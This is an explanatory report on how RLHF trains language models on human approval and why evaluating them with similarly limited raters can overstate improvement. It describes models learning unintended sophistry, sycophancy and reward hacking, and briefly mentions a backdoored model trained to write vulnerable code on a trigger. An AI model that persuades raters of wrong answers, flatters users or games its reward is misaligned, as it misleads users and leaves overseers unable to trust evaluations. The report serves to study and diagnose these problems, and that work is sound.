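# Training language models on human approval and evaluating them with the same kind of human raters

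## How models are trained on human approval, and what approval measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to produce outputs that score well on a signal derived from human judgments. People read the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model turns those marks into a numerical score, and the developers then adjust the language model until its outputs score higher. This report calls the people who mark outputs "raters"; papers also use the terms "labelers", "annotators" and "evaluators". The language model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for the rule a program uses to choose what to do.

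Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes as its main reference point a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Other researchers applied the method to summarizing text and then to following instructions, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022. By 2026 it is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on rewards that a machine can verify, and language models supply many of the judgments that people used to supply. Still, Lambert writes that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

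Raters often have only minutes to judge each output and often lack the knowledge to check it. Developers commonly ask people with the same limits whether the trained model has improved. If an output can win approval by looking right when it is wrong, training may teach the model to produce such outputs, and the people evaluating it may mistake them for improvements.

### From judgments to a trained model

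The standard method comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but followed instructions unreliably. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps.

First the contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered when someone asked it something, and it was the starting point for the later steps.

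Then came the judgments. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model: a language model altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The mathematics behind it, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

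P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the pairs, so the loss is large when the reward model scores the loser above the winner.

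That formula has no term for correctness. Each data point records that a rater placed one output above another, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the rater has picked the clearer or less wrong one. Other ways of collecting judgments don't record correctness either. Some developers use a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", some put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, and some show users of a live product two answers side by side. Developers usually reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser before training.

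In the last step, the policy writes responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce responses that score well. The reward model is used instead of human raters in this step because people could not grade every response at the pace of training.

Left alone, this process tends to find outputs that the reward model scores highly for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that the policy maximises is, on average,

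r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely costs β × 2.3. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

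Lambert derives the exact policy that would maximise this quantity. It multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and the reward model scores them one point apart, the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.25. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves, but a point gained through a confident tone has the same effect as a point gained by being right.

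Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them.

### How people judge the result

Developers usually evaluate a model trained on human preferences by asking people whether they prefer its outputs. The common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters choose the new model's output over another model's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen set of examples to work from. In the same study, raters also graded the quality of each response from 1 to 7. To compare many models, evaluators combine the results of many such pairings into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

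The same team of contractors produced the training data and did the main evaluations. As precautions, Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training, and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, where training had put helpfulness first. They also ran a small study with newly hired raters, which gave similar results. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a task. This measures their consistency, but raters can agree because they overlooked the same false sentence.

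A win rate is also hard to compare with the truth, since a wrong answer can deservedly beat a worse one. For questions that have a right answer, researchers can instead ask raters whether each output is correct. The share of outputs that raters accept is the approval rate, which depends somewhat on how researchers turn opinions into a yes or no. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had raters state their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rater who was unsure and answered 50% counted as rejecting the output.

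### Three rewards and four rates

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is what developers want, such as a program that works. Measuring it requires trusted judgments, typically from several experts with no time limit. These judgments cost too much to collect for every output. The human reward is what raters give when working alone under a time limit. The training reward is the automatic substitute that the policy is optimised against, usually a reward model.

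The training reward can differ from the true reward for two reasons. First, the reward model may mispredict the raters. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because an accident in the reward model's training gave those words a high score, though no rater would approve of the result. Second, the reward model may predict the raters well, but the raters may be mistaken. If an invented statistic persuades raters, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will also tend to score it highly.

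To see the mistakes of raters one needs a gold label, a trusted verdict on each output, which may come from untimed experts, a program's full set of tests or a known solution. With gold labels in hand, researchers can report four rates:

- Correctness is the share of outputs that are right according to the gold labels.
- Approval is the share of outputs that raters accept as right.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept.
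- The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudge, whether by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one.

Simple bookkeeping connects them:

approval = correctness × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − correctness) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 50 are right. Raters accept 70% of the right answers, which is 35, and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 20, so approval is 55%. The raters have misjudged 15 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the evaluation error rate is 35%. After training, 50 answers are still right and raters still accept 70% of those, but they now accept 65% of the wrong ones. Approval rises to 67.5% and the error rate rises to 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

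Every point of approval that the model gained is a point of additional error. But a developer who has only the approval rate cannot know this, because quite different changes would have produced the same rise:

| What changed | Right answers per 100 | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Approval | Evaluation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 50 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 35% |
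| Wrong answers became more convincing | 50 | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Right answers became easier to recognise | 50 | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| More answers became right | about 92 | 70% | 40% | 67.5% | about 31% |

If raters consistently accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, turning a wrong answer into a right one raises its chance of approval by only 30 percentage points. Correctness must then rise by about 42 points for approval to rise by 12.5. Approval therefore understates progress when raters are poor but their acceptance rates stay fixed. It can overstate progress only if those rates change.

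Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This is sensible because if training fixed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to spot, and the rate would rise even though no single answer had become more persuasive. But the identity above needs the rate over all wrong answers, so their published false positive rates can't be substituted directly into it. Their formulas for the false positive rate and the error rate also print the symbol for the training reward where the human reward belongs, though their wording makes clear that they mean people's judgments.

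### Sophistry, sycophancy and reward hacking

Wen and colleagues use the term unintended sophistry (U-Sophistry) for cases where training makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers without its developers intending this. The term does not imply that the model plans to mislead anyone, and the rates above measure only what raters accept.

Reward hacking is the broader notion of raising the training reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Most well-known cases are easy to spot. Wen and colleagues list a boat in a video game that circled and repeatedly hit the same target for points, and a summarising model whose summaries became barely readable after training on an automatic score. Such cases waste effort, but a developer who reads a few outputs notices the problem and discards the model. Unintended sophistry survives that check because the developer, like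 the raters, has limited time, and the outputs look fine.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes it from sophistry by the relation between the prompt and the response: a sycophantic response agrees with a belief the user has expressed. Sophistry needs no such belief. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a contract without giving an opinion of it may accept a clause that the model made up, and so be misled without being flattered. The two overlap when raters approve of agreeable answers, because a model can then get a wrong answer accepted by agreeing with them. A sycophantic answer can also fail to mislead anyone, as when the user recognises the flattery.

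Finally, researchers sometimes induce sophistry on purpose to study it. Sharma and colleagues, in the human study attached to their 2023 work on sycophancy, prompted a model to deceive its readers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained one to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Such experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce the behaviour. The difference also affects detection. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activations. It had picked out the flawed code of Hubinger's model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, which had gone through ordinary RLHF.

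### The argument

The worry about training on approval and then evaluating by approval can now take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Raters with little time, information or expertise make systematic mistakes.
2. Evaluators of the same kind, meaning raters (perhaps different people) who work under the same limits, make the same mistakes.
3. Training amplifies outputs that exploit those mistakes.
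4. What exploits the training reward also convinces real people.

Therefore the approval of such evaluators overstates how much the model has improved, and the evaluators become worse at catching its errors.

The argument depends on raters' errors being systematic: raters must tend to make the same mistakes on the same kind of output, for instance by favoring answers that sound confident. If they accepted wrong answers purely at random, undeserved approval would not correlate with any feature of the answers, and a reward model could not learn to predict it.

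If raters' blind spots were unrelated, a second rater would catch much of what the first missed. *Rater State Bias* argues that conditions raters share can correlate their biases, and that the usual quality control, checking whether raters agree, does not remove the bias in that case.

Amplification turns a fixed flaw in the measuring instrument into a growing one. Without it, the acceptance rates would stay constant and approval would lag behind real gains, as the arithmetic above showed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formal account of how optimising against a learned reward can enlarge a sycophantic bias already present in the preference data.

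Training on approval can still improve a model. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a truthfulness benchmark. Suppose that in the 100-answer example training had raised the number of correct answers from 50 to 60, while raters came to accept 65% of wrong answers. Approval would rise from 55% to 68%, a gain of 13 points for a real gain of 10. The evaluation error rate would rise from 35% to 44%, and the model's remaining errors would be harder to find.

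The most demanding premise is that an exploit of the training reward also works on people. During training, only a stand-in for human raters scores the policy's outputs. A trick that works on the stand-in may look absurd to a person, as with the boat and the unreadable summaries, and then approval falls and the developers notice the problem. Wen and colleagues suspected that exploits would often carry over, because a reward model trained on human choices is likely to share human weaknesses. In their experiment, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed. Because the premise is about people, testing it requires human raters, whose verdicts researchers compare with gold labels.

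## The mistakes hurried and non-expert raters make

The first premise of the argument requires raters to err consistently in one direction, for instance by favoring answers that sound confident. Random slips, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, affect good and bad answers alike and cancel out over thousands of judgments.

### What random slips do to a reward model

If careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and one label in five then flips at random, the share of labels that favour A falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.4 points to about 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half. Random mistakes therefore don't reverse the ranking, but developers need more labels to detect it.

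Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and the loser in some of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected. Wu then trained reward models on the result and tested them on untouched pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses halved only when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small reward model, and about 33% for a larger one. Swapping half the labels leaves no information in them, and the reward models then became unsure of everything but did not learn reversed preferences.

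Which labels were wrong mattered much more. Wu also swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. The signal nearly vanished, and the small reward model reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact and reversed 23%. Hurried raters probably also rely most on tone or length in close calls, although Wu's swaps were artificial and don't test that.

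### Confident prose

The clearest evidence of a lean comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction set the tone of each output: cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple, or complex. Some outputs had no such instruction. Workers from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, then checked 1,500 outputs for seven kinds of error, and the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 to estimate the true rates. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found an error, leaving out outputs that refused the request:

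| Tone requested | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the request's content, workers | Misstated the request's content, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Carelessness alone can't explain why the batch with more errors drew fewer flags. If workers had caught a fixed share of the wrong outputs and wrongly flagged a smaller fixed share of the right ones, the batch with more errors would have drawn more flags. Even if every flag was correct, workers caught at most one in eleven of the factual errors in authoritative outputs and at most 57% of those in cautious ones.

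The figures in the researchers' column are uncertain. The 300 outputs are spread over five tones, about 60 each, so 24.6% is roughly 14 wrong outputs and 12.5% roughly six. A few different outputs could change the order of the tones. The researchers also admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges. These problems are much less likely to explain the shortfall in the workers' flags, because it is about 22 points for authoritative outputs and 5 for cautious ones.

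These workers were also in a hurry. They earned 60p for checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes on each pair, including any web searches.

An earlier experiment in the same work suggests how style affects judgments of fact. To check workers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an output that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated these outputs lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked them as less factually accurate, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a general impression first and then find errors to match. If so, they would judge the facts in a pleasing answer more leniently.

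Raters may also have overrated whole models because of their tone. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models to copy ChatGPT's answers. On 255 prompts, 71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the copies with ChatGPT without knowing which was which, with three workers rating each prompt. They rated about 70% of the copies' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had learned ChatGPT's tone. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's outputs to be authoritative in tone before training and 98% afterwards.

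Gudibande and colleagues concluded that workers without expertise or much time had missed the errors. That is likely, but their evidence is indirect. Nobody checked the 255 answers for accuracy, and most of the prompts were not trivia questions. The copies had also become much better at following instructions, so some of the approval was deserved.

### Persuasive and agreeable answers

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because it is well argued. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision. In each test a user stated a misconception, and crowd workers chose between a response that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued convincingly that the user was right. Five workers judged each pair without looking anything up. To make each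 false response strong, the researchers generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Workers tended to choose the truthful response, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, assigned a higher probability of being true. The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so the responses were not flattering them. When workers chose the false response, it had presumably persuaded them.

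Some choices counted as mistakes may not be mistakes. The hardest group of misconceptions includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a sensible person could defend, and Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of their misconceptions may be factual. The comparison was also lopsided, because each false response had been selected over thousands of others. It measures how far a strong effort to mislead can push raters, which matters because training also searches for high-scoring answers. Ordinary output from a model not asked to deceive would mislead raters less often.

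The same researchers asked whether a model could learn what raters favour. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 traits, including which was more truthful, which was more authoritative, and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple weighting of these traits predicted the human choice in 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A model can therefore easily learn any trait that raters overvalue. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single trait changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful response.

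Later work has weakened this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The effect was often largest where the user was right, and rewarding agreement in those cases is not a mistake. Raters still tend to favour agreement, but the tendency is uneven and varies with the subject and with how developers collect the judgments. It may be stronger when raters are the ones being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher quality.

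### Raters who can check

Programming answers are easier to check than most, because a reader who doubts one can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 12 people with programming backgrounds, 11 of them students, questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another. Each question came with one answer by a person and one by the free version of ChatGPT. The participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or about two minutes an answer. They could search the web, and all of them ran some code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it.

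The 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Seven said its logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in it. With so few participants, only a strong link would have shown up.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had been wrong on five of the eight questions, or 63%, so a preference for its answer did not indicate that it was right. These percentages come from a few dozen judgments, so the exact figures would shift in a larger study.

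### Unsteady choices and prior expectations

The human part of Wu's study tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, the participant did not object. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four swaps, and many wrote a justification that fitted the rejected response. One praised a passage as specific and accurate although it described Lucifer as a planet.

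Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. The swap came after the choice, so in a real project the recorded label would still have been the participant's own. Some participants also noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Developers have more reason to worry that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. By itself, this suggests random error, which weakens a reward model without biasing it. The errors would bias the model only if raters decided close calls by the same irrelevant cue.

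Developers can use language models as judges instead of people, and Wu tested 15 of them in a similar way. When Wu calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response, nine almost always corrected the error, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead argued that the other response was better, the typical model agreed more than 90% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4's ratings of the copies followed the same trends as the crowd's, so replacing people with a model does not necessarily remove the preference for confident prose.

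What people hear about a model beforehand can also bias their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use on three tasks: producing an image to match a target, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker one. Initial ratings of the model's intelligence averaged 5.46 out of 7 when it was oversold and 4.79 when it was undersold. The gap narrowed during the session but did not close. The quality of the work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on the model's real strength and not on the description.

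Morabito and colleagues then looked at what changed people's impressions of a model. The quality of the work did not predict how far someone's impression had moved, but whether they said the model had met their expectations did. Part of that link is automatic, because the same person gave both opinions in the same session. The researchers conclude that preference data from users may reflect expectations at least as much as capability. However, their participants rated a model as a whole and knew its supposed name, which a blind comparison like the one Gudibande and colleagues ran would hide. A reward model that reads only an answer's text also can't learn to reward expectations, because they aren't part of the text. Expectations can distort evaluations in which people know which product they are using.

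Neither 2026 study asked people to find errors in an answer. All the direct counts of missed errors above date from 2023. Kabir and colleagues counted the errors people missed in answers from GPT-3.5, which was at least partly wrong on 52% of the 517 programming questions they checked. Current models make fewer mistakes, so those counts can't be applied to them.

### What raters get right

Much of what developers ask raters to judge is style or usefulness, and raters are often well placed to do so. A reader can tell, for example, whether a product description reads well. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, workers agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a reasonable request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) and less well on whether it had made a factual error (0.64). Refusals also lowered their overall quality scores the most, while factual errors lowered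 them much less. That weighting is sensible when a request has no factual content. But developers usually collect only one overall preference, so a reward model can't separate the judgments raters were competent to make from the ones they weren't.

Raters also do better than chance on many questions of fact. Kabir's programmers rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's, 4.41 against 3.21 out of 5, and Sharma's workers usually chose the true answer. But good average accuracy can hide frequent errors on some kinds of question. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparisons the better answer also sounds better, and raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other 20, a hesitant right answer faces a confident wrong one, and raters choose correctly only 35% of the time. Overall they are right 79% of the time, which developers would probably accept. A reward model trained on their choices will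 still score the confident wrong answer higher in those 20 cases, and more labels from the same raters will only reinforce the error.

Better pay and instructions help to some extent. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from two groups of raters, and the group that had first gone through the list of errors gave scores that tracked those errors more closely. They suggest training a chosen group of raters and giving them incentives, which they expect would solve part of the problem. However, their own workers were already paid decently, were explicitly told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and had done well on attention checks, and they still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found.

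The errors most likely to remain after these remedies take longer to check than to read. Examples include an invented detail in a confident summary, a logic flaw in code that runs and comes with a good explanation, and a plausibly argued false claim that the rater has no way to look up. Even attentive, motivated raters miss such errors, because finding one can take ten minutes and the task may allow only three.

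## What makes evaluators the same kind of rater as trainers

A rater who misses an invented detail does limited harm if evaluators later catch it. The argument's second premise is that evaluators of the same kind will tend to miss it too, even if they are different people. Whether they are the same kind depends on how the developer recruited them, what instructions they follow, how much time they have and what they know.

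### Four degrees of sameness

It helps to break one rater's verdict on an output into parts:

rating = truth + error from the limits + error from the pool + personal habits + slips

Slips are random. Personal habits belong to one rater, such as a contractor's liking for bulleted lists. Error from the pool affects everyone whom a developer recruits and instructs in the same way, for instance when they all follow the same ill-judged guideline. Error from the limits affects anyone who has three minutes, no way to look things up or no training in the subject. How much of this an evaluation can reveal depends on who does it:

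| Who evaluates | What they can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The people who supplied the training judgments | Slips | Everything they habitually get wrong |
| New people from the same pool | Personal habits of the training raters | Errors that come from recruitment, instructions or limits |
| A different pool under the same limits | Effects of one vendor, one set of instructions or one culture | Errors almost anyone would make under those limits |
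| A pool with more time, information or skill | Errors that take longer to check than to read | Errors that the better pool also makes |

Evaluators are the same kind of rater as trainers if they would miss the same errors. For example, a model might give a clear, polite answer about a medicine but get the dose wrong. A rater who approved that answer during training would probably approve it again during evaluation. A new recruit from the same vendor would know no more pharmacology, and raters from another country might dislike the tone but would also miss the wrong dose. A pharmacist with ten minutes to check the answer would catch the error, so only the pharmacist is a different kind of rater in this sense.

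A language model that judges in people's place can also share their errors. Tests that use human labels as their reference may miss this and tend to favour such a model, because it agrees with the humans. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, and includes simulations in which the model and the humans lean towards the same wrong label. The new test was less affected by this problem than competing tests, but was still affected.

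### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

Now lump together everything that a group of raters gets wrong in common and call it b. Each rater also adds independent noise, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The average of n ratings then misses the truth by b plus the average of the n noise terms. Squaring that and taking the expected value gives

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, a single rater has an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Averaging four raters reduces it to 0.08, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.05. With a thousand raters it would still be about 0.04, because adding raters reduces only the noise.

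A bias that is the same for every output would do no harm in a comparison of two models, since it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What a developer measures is

measured gain = true gain + (b after training − b before training)

The bias b can inflate the measured gain when it depends on the output. The crowd workers who flagged fewer factual errors in authoritative text, even though it contained more, had this kind of bias. If training makes a model's prose more authoritative, b rises too, and adding raters from the same pool makes the measurement more precise without removing the inflation.

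The formula also shows why agreement between raters doesn't prove accuracy. Subtracting one rater's score from another's cancels b and leaves only noise, so agreement depends on σ, not b. Suppose a developer screens and coaches raters until σ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Agreement is now much higher, and a single rater does as well as sixteen did before, with an error of 0.05. But 0.04 of that error still comes from the mistake the raters share. Raters can also agree on a wrong yes-or-no verdict. If each rater in a pool has a 90% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, any two of them will agree about it 82% of the time.

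Correcting agreement for chance gives a more accurate measure of consistency, but it still does not measure b. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends statistics that subtract the agreement expected from guessing, because raw agreement can overstate reliability. In a choice between two equally likely options, for example, 73% raw agreement becomes about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

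To learn about b, a developer needs verdicts from outside the pool. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favour their own outputs when acting as judges, includes such a comparison. Three trained in-house annotators scored each output. The researchers removed annotators who kept failing attention checks, measured how often all three agreed (81%), and compared the annotators with a more expert team on 210 randomly chosen items. The annotators' accuracy against that team averaged 91%. Only the comparison with experts could have exposed a mistake that the whole in-house team made. But the experts had trained on the same guidelines, so the comparison might have missed a flaw in the guidelines.

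### What InstructGPT's held-out raters tested

OpenAI's InstructGPT from 2022 is a useful case because its developers, Ouyang and colleagues, described their raters in detail and also tried new ones. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates had to match the researchers' own labels when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff for each. They also had to write good responses to delicate prompts and state which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

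None of these tests directly measured whether a candidate could find a factual error. Selecting candidates who agree with the researchers reduces noise and moves the pool towards the researchers' judgments. This selection improves accuracy only where the researchers are right and the candidates can understand why.

In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained on its labelers' judgments might not match the preferences of any broader group. One of its two checks on this was a small study with newly hired, or held-out, raters, who came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training raters did.

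In another test, the researchers split the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on.

These results are good evidence that the model did not merely learn the quirks of about 40 people. If it had, new raters would have liked it less, and the reward model would have lost much more than three points of accuracy on a new group. Most of what the model learned was evidently common to raters in general, but that includes both sound judgment and shared mistakes, and neither check can separate them. A new rater from Upwork has the same reasons to accept a fluent false sentence as the original raters had.

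The held-out raters also agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did, 77.3% against 72.6%. This probably doesn't mean that skipping the screening test made them more accurate. They may have judged easier pairs or relied more on the same visible cues.

One shared error in InstructGPT, excessive hedging, probably came from the instructions to raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned that preference. New raters given the same instruction would have rewarded the same hedging, no matter how many there were. The researchers noticed the problem because they read the answers themselves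 and knew that a cannonball would smash a pumpkin.

### What the other benchmarks added

The researchers also tested InstructGPT on measures that relied less on raters' preferences, and found gains and losses that the win rate could not have shown.

InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness did not extend to its smallest model, which did slightly worse on the TruthfulQA benchmark than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarising, the share of outputs with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The contractors flagged these outputs themselves, so in principle the share could also have fallen because made-up information became harder to spot. A real decrease is more likely, because the contractors had the source text and could check outputs against it.

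InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but no less toxic when it did not, according to both an automatic scorer and human raters. It showed no significant improvement on two benchmarks for social bias.

After the standard training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, including two for reading comprehension and one for French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. Raters liked the models trained with and without this change about equally, and the developers learned of the losses from tests with known answers.

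This does not show that the raters were careless. Even perfect raters can judge only the responses they are shown. These raters saw responses to customers' prompts, most of which asked for writing or ideas, and the two models may well have been equally good on those.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this sort of examination. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. So for most current models, nobody outside the developer can tell how much the evaluators differ from the people who supplied the training data.

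### Shared working conditions

Raters can share errors because they work for the same vendor under the same instructions. Lambert describes how developers buy preference data from vendors, first agreeing with them on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. A typical small contract costs about half a million dollars and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches. Calibration brings the raters' judgments closer to the buyer's view and to one another. If the developer then orders an evaluation from the same vendor under the same instructions, the evaluators will at best be new people from the same pool.

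OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This helps when raters recognize what they don't know, but a fluent answer can make them feel more competent than they are. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, all 19 found the instructions clear, and six found the work repetitive. Conditions differ between projects, and these 19 were about half of a small team in regular contact with the researchers, so their answers may not reflect conditions elsewhere.

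*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises public reporting on data work, which describes low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads, little support and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. Most of that evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling. There is little documentation of whether people who rank chatbot answers work under similar strain.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) then considers how strain would change the data if it did affect rankings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that exhausted or distressed raters might prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of all judgments come from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the share of all judgments favoring that answer rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, however many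 raters there are. This shift is another instance of b, but its cause could come and go.

Correlation between raters does a different kind of damage. People in the same office with the same supervisor and the same bad week tend to err together, so each extra person adds less information. Survey statisticians calculate the loss with the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the size of a cluster and ρ the correlation within it. Clusters of 200 raters with a correlation of 0.1 give D = 20.9, so 1,000 raters carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. If each rater gives one judgment, the margin of error on a preference near 50% grows from about 3 points to about 14. A shift of 3 points would be lost in it, and the developers would have little chance of noticing.

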